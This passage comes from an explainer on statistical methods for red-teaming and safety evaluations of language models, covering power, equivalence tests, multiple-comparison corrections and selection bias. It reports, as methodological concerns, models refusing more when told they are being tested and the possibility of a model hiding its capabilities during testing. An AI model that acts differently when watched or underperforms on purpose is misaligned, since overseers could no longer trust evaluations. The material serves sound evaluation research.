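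A study can also be large enough for some of its comparisons and too small for others. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with 250 prompts each and found significant differences within 14 of the 21 pairs. At success rates around 25%, its unpaired test has 80% power only for gaps of about 11 percentage points or more, so the models in the other seven pairs could differ by several points.

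### Supporting a claim of no difference

A developer may want to show that an update has not made a model less safe, or that a framing affects two models equally. A nonsignificant result supports neither claim, because researchers can always get one by using too few prompts.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, rather than that there is no difference, and researchers need evidence to reject that assumption. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each of those limits.

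Suppose two models are each tested on a different set of 100 prompts, and attacks succeed on 20 prompts in each set. The measured difference in success rate is zero, but its 90% interval runs from −9.3 to +9.3 percentage points. The study supports equivalence within a margin of 10 points but not within 5.

A study needs about 1,100 different prompts per model to have an 80% chance of showing that two models' rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, when both true rates are 20%. If both models receive the same prompts and their results differ on only 10% of them, about 340 prompts are enough. Showing that an interaction is smaller than 5 points takes about 2,200 independent responses in each of the four cells. Papers that report a single average because "no interaction" was found rarely have that much data.

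The margin should reflect the harm at stake, and researchers should set it before they see the results. A margin of 5 percentage points might be reasonable for mild profanity. It would be useless for weapons requests that succeed 1% of the time on one model and 3% on another, because the models would count as equivalent even though the second is three times as vulnerable. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how rewording affects judge models, discloses that its margin was chosen after the first judge's results were seen. It also notes that a small estimate isn't evidence of a small effect if the test could not have detected an effect of that size.

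### Tests with no failures

When a harm is rare, the model often passes every test. Kaur calculates how much such a result should change our beliefs by comparing the hypothesis that the model has an elevated harm rate, p, with the hypothesis that it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur takes to be half of p.

If the trials are independent, a model with harm rate p passes n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

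likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. If p is 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so 138 clean prompts halve them. That would lower a 50% belief in elevated risk to 33%. If p is 0.1%, even 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77, which lowers a 50% belief only to 44%.

| Elevated harm rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
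|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of an elevated rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

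A test with no failures can still be strong evidence about more common harms. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts without a failure cut the odds of elevated risk almost 14-fold. Even one failure in 520 would favour the acceptable rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average.

The exact numbers depend on what harm rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate were zero instead of half the elevated rate, 69 clean prompts would be enough to halve the odds of an elevated rate of 1%. Developers can avoid choosing either rate by reporting an upper limit on the harm rate, which is 0.57% at 95% confidence after 520 clean prompts.

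The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the number of clean prompts needed to halve the odds doubles to 277.

### What counts as one trial?

Prompts written from a shared template are not independent, so a clean result on them is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4, and they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

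Published results don't always make clear whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't state in the card how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

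In adaptive testing, an expert or an automated attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the previous responses. These prompts depend on each other, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. An independent second trial needs a fresh start, with another expert or a new random seed.

One such trial can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.11, which cuts the odds of elevated risk ninefold. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds by the same factor.

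A high success rate alone doesn't make a campaign informative. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67 (10% / 15%), which is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. If the two success rates are equal, a failure provides no evidence either way.

Developers can estimate the first of these rates by running the same procedure on a reference model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the success rate. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires models that are known to be acceptable. If the target model detects that it is being tested and hides what it can do, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high for the target, and a failed campaign will be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

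## What goes wrong when a study makes hundreds of comparisons?

A study of ten models has 45 pairs to compare. If it compares every pair in 12 harm categories, it runs 540 tests. Even if the models were all equally safe, about 27 of these tests would be significant at the 5% level. The false positives also tend to cluster. Each model belongs to nine pairs in every category, so a few lucky refusals can make it look safer than several others at once.

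The number of comparisons grows even faster in designs with two factors. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 possible pairwise comparisons.

### Two error rates and three corrections

Statisticians group tests into families and control one of two error rates in each family. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, it is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If a study controls this rate at 5% and flags 40 vulnerable cells, about two of them may be false positives.

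The table shows three corrections applied to six invented p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Each correction sets a limit for each p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
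| 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Results kept | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Without correction, five of the six results are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by six, which leaves one significant. Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by six, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by five, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. This leaves two significant. Both methods control the family-wise error rate.

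Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest p-value within its limit, here 0.031, and keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values. The third result survives even though 0.027 is above its own limit. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives an equivalent formula for adjusted p-values. With M tests, the i-th smallest p-value becomes

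adjusted p = the smallest value of M × p(j) / j, for all j from i to M.

For the third result, 6 × 0.027/3 is 0.054 and 6 × 0.031/4 is 0.0465, so the adjusted value is 0.0465.

Holm never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni and gives the same guarantee, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning four models, using 300 jailbreak prompts. One experiment gave p-values of 0.014, 0.022, 0.059 and less than 0.001. The paper used Bonferroni's limit of 0.0125, which only the smallest p-value meets. Holm would have kept three of the four results.

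In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail tests, the chance of separating the best condition from all the others was 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm and 26% with Benjamini–Hochberg. For 30 or more test items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation between comparisons on the same items. Romano–Wolf can give too many false positives when one outcome is very rare, as successful attacks often are. If any condition has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's.

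### Choosing the family

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. The table shows the effect of a Bonferroni correction on the earlier example of two models with success rates of 20% and 30%, now compared within one harm category.

| Tests in the family | Power with 290 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 290 |
| 12 (one pair of models, every category) | 47% | 510 |
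| 45 (every pair, one category) | 32% | 620 |
| 540 (every pair, every category) | 13% | 840 |

If the study corrected for all 540 tests as one family, it would miss this 10-point gap 87% of the time. That is a serious drawback if a missed vulnerability does more damage than a false alarm. A team can instead screen without correction and retest the flagged cells on new prompts. If 27 cells were false positives, a second test at the 5% level would leave only one or two.

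A family should contain the tests that support one claim. A claim that two models differ in at least one harm category depends on 12 tests, while a claim about the most striking result in the whole grid depends on all 540. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) declares two families before looking at any p-values, one for neighbouring models in a ranking and one for all pairs. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) divides 2,496 tests into 16 families of 156, one for each combination of model and domain.

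Researchers should choose the family of tests before seeing the results, because the choice can affect which results count as findings. The fine-tuning study ran 16 tests in two experiments and treated them as four families of four. The results with p-values of 0.014 and 0.022 remain significant after Holm correction within those families, but neither would if all 16 tests were one family.

### Refusals in six languages

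*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often models refuse when told they are being tested. The study used four models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Sarvam-M) in six languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada), which makes 24 combinations of model and language. Each combination received the same 199 harmful and 200 benign requests under five conditions.

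The main comparison was between a note announcing a scored safety evaluation and no note. A second comparison used two notes that both said responses were being logged, but only one mentioned review by a safety team. The researchers applied Holm's correction to each family of 24 tests.

| Comparison | Requests | Significant before Holm | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation or no note | Harmful | 23 | 23 |
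| Safety evaluation or no note | Benign | 10 | 3 |
| Safety-team review or ordinary logging | Harmful | 11 | 4 |
| Any difference among the five conditions | Harmful | 23 | 23 |
| Any difference among the five conditions | Benign | 13 | 7 |

(The paper gives only corrected results for the first two rows. The uncorrected numbers follow from its counts of changed responses.)

Announcing a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points, an effect large enough to remain significant after correction in almost every combination. Mentioning a safety team raised refusals in all 24 combinations, by an average of 4.6 points (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7), but this smaller effect remained significant in only four. The lack of significance in the other 20 does not show that they were unaffected.

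A single test of the average effect across all 24 combinations shows whether mentioning a safety team matters in general, and it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method, applied to the separate tests, shows which combinations have enough evidence on their own, and with about 200 requests each, most don't.

### Comparing significance labels

Another note told the models that their responses were being logged for service quality. It multiplied the odds of refusing a harmful request by 1.19 for Gemma, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.33, and by 1.10 for Sarvam-M, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.22. The effect is significant for Gemma and not for Sarvam-M, but that doesn't show that the note affects the two models differently.

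To test for an interaction, researchers have to compare the effects directly. The effects are 0.174 and 0.095 in log-odds, a difference of 0.079. Dividing the width of each log-odds interval by 3.92 gives the standard error of that effect, and combining the two gives a standard error of 0.077 for the difference. The effects are only about one standard error apart, so there is no good evidence of an interaction.

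The same note multiplied the odds by 1.30 for Qwen3 32B and 1.06 for Qwen2.5 72B. Again only the first effect is significant, but these two are 2.8 standard errors apart. That is evidence of an interaction, even after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs of models. Both pairs of models have the same significance labels, and only the direct comparison distinguishes them. (These calculations treat the estimates for different models as independent.)

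When an effect is the same in two models, it will often be labeled significant in one and not in the other by chance. With 80% power for each model, this happens in 32% of studies (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With 50% power, it happens in half of them. With ten models and 80% power for each, all ten results will be significant in only 11% of studies.

The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Garg and colleagues note that the effect of the notes on benign requests is significant in every Indic language but not in English. But announcing a safety evaluation multiplied the odds of refusing a benign request by similar amounts in English (1.72) and Tamil (1.87). The English estimate is less precise because the models rarely refused benign English requests.

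A wrong baseline can also produce many false interactions. Suppose a framing raises an attack's success rate by 10 points and a change of language raises it by 5. If the two together raise it by 15, the combination is worse than either part alone, but there is no interaction, because 15 is the sum of the separate effects. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested the "worse than either part alone" criterion on data about how models describe people with different identities. In 150 datasets built to contain no interactions, each with 738 pairs of identities, the criterion flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. The paper's own method, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects and controls the family-wise error rate, flagged an average of 0.09.

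### 108 coefficients with stars

An and colleagues report 108 coefficients from their experiment on manipulative phrasing, with nine for each of six models on each of two outcomes, accuracy and acceptance of a wrong answer suggested by the user. One star marks a p-value below 0.05, two stars below 0.01, and three below 0.001. Their standard errors account for the repeated use of each question, but they mention no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the factors had any effect, about five coefficients would still have at least one star by chance.

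More than half of the coefficients have stars, so chance can't explain most of the stars. At least 55 coefficients have two or three stars. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the 55th smallest of 108 p-values is 0.05 × 55/108, or about 0.025, so all of these would remain significant after that correction.

The results with a single star are less secure. One of them is that an instruction to please the user lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, though the same instruction also lowered accuracy in the other five models. Readers could apply Holm's correction themselves if the paper published exact p-values rather than only stars.

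### The best of 20 attacks

Choosing the highest of many scores creates a bias even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 30%, and a team tries each on 50 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 6.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the centre, so the best attack will score about 42%. The worst will score about 18%, a gap of 24 points between equally effective attacks.

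| Attacks compared | Best score with 50 prompts | With 200 prompts | With 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 34% | 32% |
| 20 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| 100 | 46% | 38% | 34% |

The bias is smaller if all the attacks use the same prompts and tend to succeed on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.6 between attacks, the best of 20 would score about 38% on 50 prompts.

The remedy is to use half of the prompts to choose the attack and the other half to estimate its success rate. The second half played no part in the choice, so the chosen attack will score 30% there on average. But the estimate is less precise. With 25 prompts in the second half, the standard error rises from 6.5 to 9.2 percentage points.

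*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias on 14 general benchmarks, none of them for jailbreaks. The researchers split each benchmark in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The leader's average scores on the two halves differed by 2.4 points in a typical benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, they estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

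Automated attacks need an extra precaution, because the search may have adapted to the prompts it used. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method for prompt searches in general. After the search, researchers fix the shortlist of candidates and split a separate set of test items many times. In each split, one part determines each candidate's weight and the other provides the scores. Averaging over the splits wastes less data than splitting once. But different splits can favour different candidates, so the result measures how well the selection rule works rather than how well any single attack does.

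### Choices made after seeing the results

Corrections cover only the tests that researchers count. A team also decides which judge to use, which responses to exclude and how to group harm categories. Five such decisions with two options each allow 32 analyses. If the team makes these decisions after seeing the data, it may settle on an analysis that gives a significant result without running the other 31. In *RefusalBench*, a decision about one faulty judge's labels reversed the apparent effect of a cautious system prompt on DeepSeek R1.

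Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a red-teaming study, the plan should name the models, requests, attacks and judge, and state the counting rule, exclusions, main comparisons and correction for multiple comparisons. The team can still run other analyses, but it should label them exploratory.

*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents' safety, separates the two kinds of analysis in this way. It applies a Bonferroni correction to 18 planned comparisons, of which 16 remain significant, and treats its uncorrected results for individual scenarios as exploratory. But its tests treat repeated runs of a scenario as independent, which makes the p-values too small, and neither planning the comparisons nor correcting for their number fixes that. With only one run per configuration, 13 of the 16 results held up consistently.

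Preregistration is less useful when researchers already know how the models perform on a public benchmark, and it doesn't suit open-ended exploration. A team that can't plan its analysis in advance can explore half of its requests and then test the findings on the other half.

### Do hierarchical models remove the need for correction?

Some statisticians argue that hierarchical models make most corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. These models partially pool the estimates, which makes extreme results less extreme, whereas a correction requires stronger evidence without changing the estimates.

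In the simplest case, pooling multiplies each cell's distance from the average by

B = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ² is the true variance between cells and s² is the sampling variance of each cell's rate. In the example of 20 identical attacks, sampling error explains nearly all the spread. The model should therefore estimate a τ close to zero and pull the best attack's 42% back towards 30%. If the true rates instead had a standard deviation of 10 points, B would be 100/(100 + 42), or 0.70, and an attack that scored 42% would get an estimate of 38%.

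Pooling multiplies the difference between two cells by B, which is less than 1, and its standard error by √B, so the difference shrinks more than its standard error. The original difference must therefore exceed 1.96/√B of its original standard errors for the pooled interval to exclude zero. This threshold is 2.3 when B is 0.7 and 6.2 when B is 0.1. It is higher when the cells barely differ and lower when they differ a lot, which is more sensible than a fixed penalty for the number of tests.

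The argument for pooling depends on the model being right. With only a few cells, the estimate of τ is poor. Pooling can also hide a single very vulnerable cell, and it doesn't guarantee any particular family-wise error rate. Rahul and colleagues tested MAIHDA, a hierarchical model, on data without interactions, and it falsely detected at least one in 73% or more of the datasets. Their own method did so in 20%, well above its 5% target, because rounding answers to a questionnaire scale creates apparent interactions.

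Hierarchical models are still a good default for estimating many rates at once. Researchers who single out cells as vulnerable should also apply a correction or retest those cells on new prompts.

### Searching for any failure

A search for any failure needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to give forbidden help, a person confirms that the response is harmful, and the prompt works again, then the model can fail in that way, no matter how many prompts the tester tried.

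Confirmation matters because even an accurate judge will raise some false alarms over thousands of attempts. Reproducing a real failure can also take many attempts. If a prompt works 2% of the time, the tester needs about 150 more responses for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed again.

The number of attempts matters again when researchers use the failure to estimate a rate or compare models. If one model fails once in 10,000 attempts and another doesn't fail in 100, that doesn't show that the first model is less safe.
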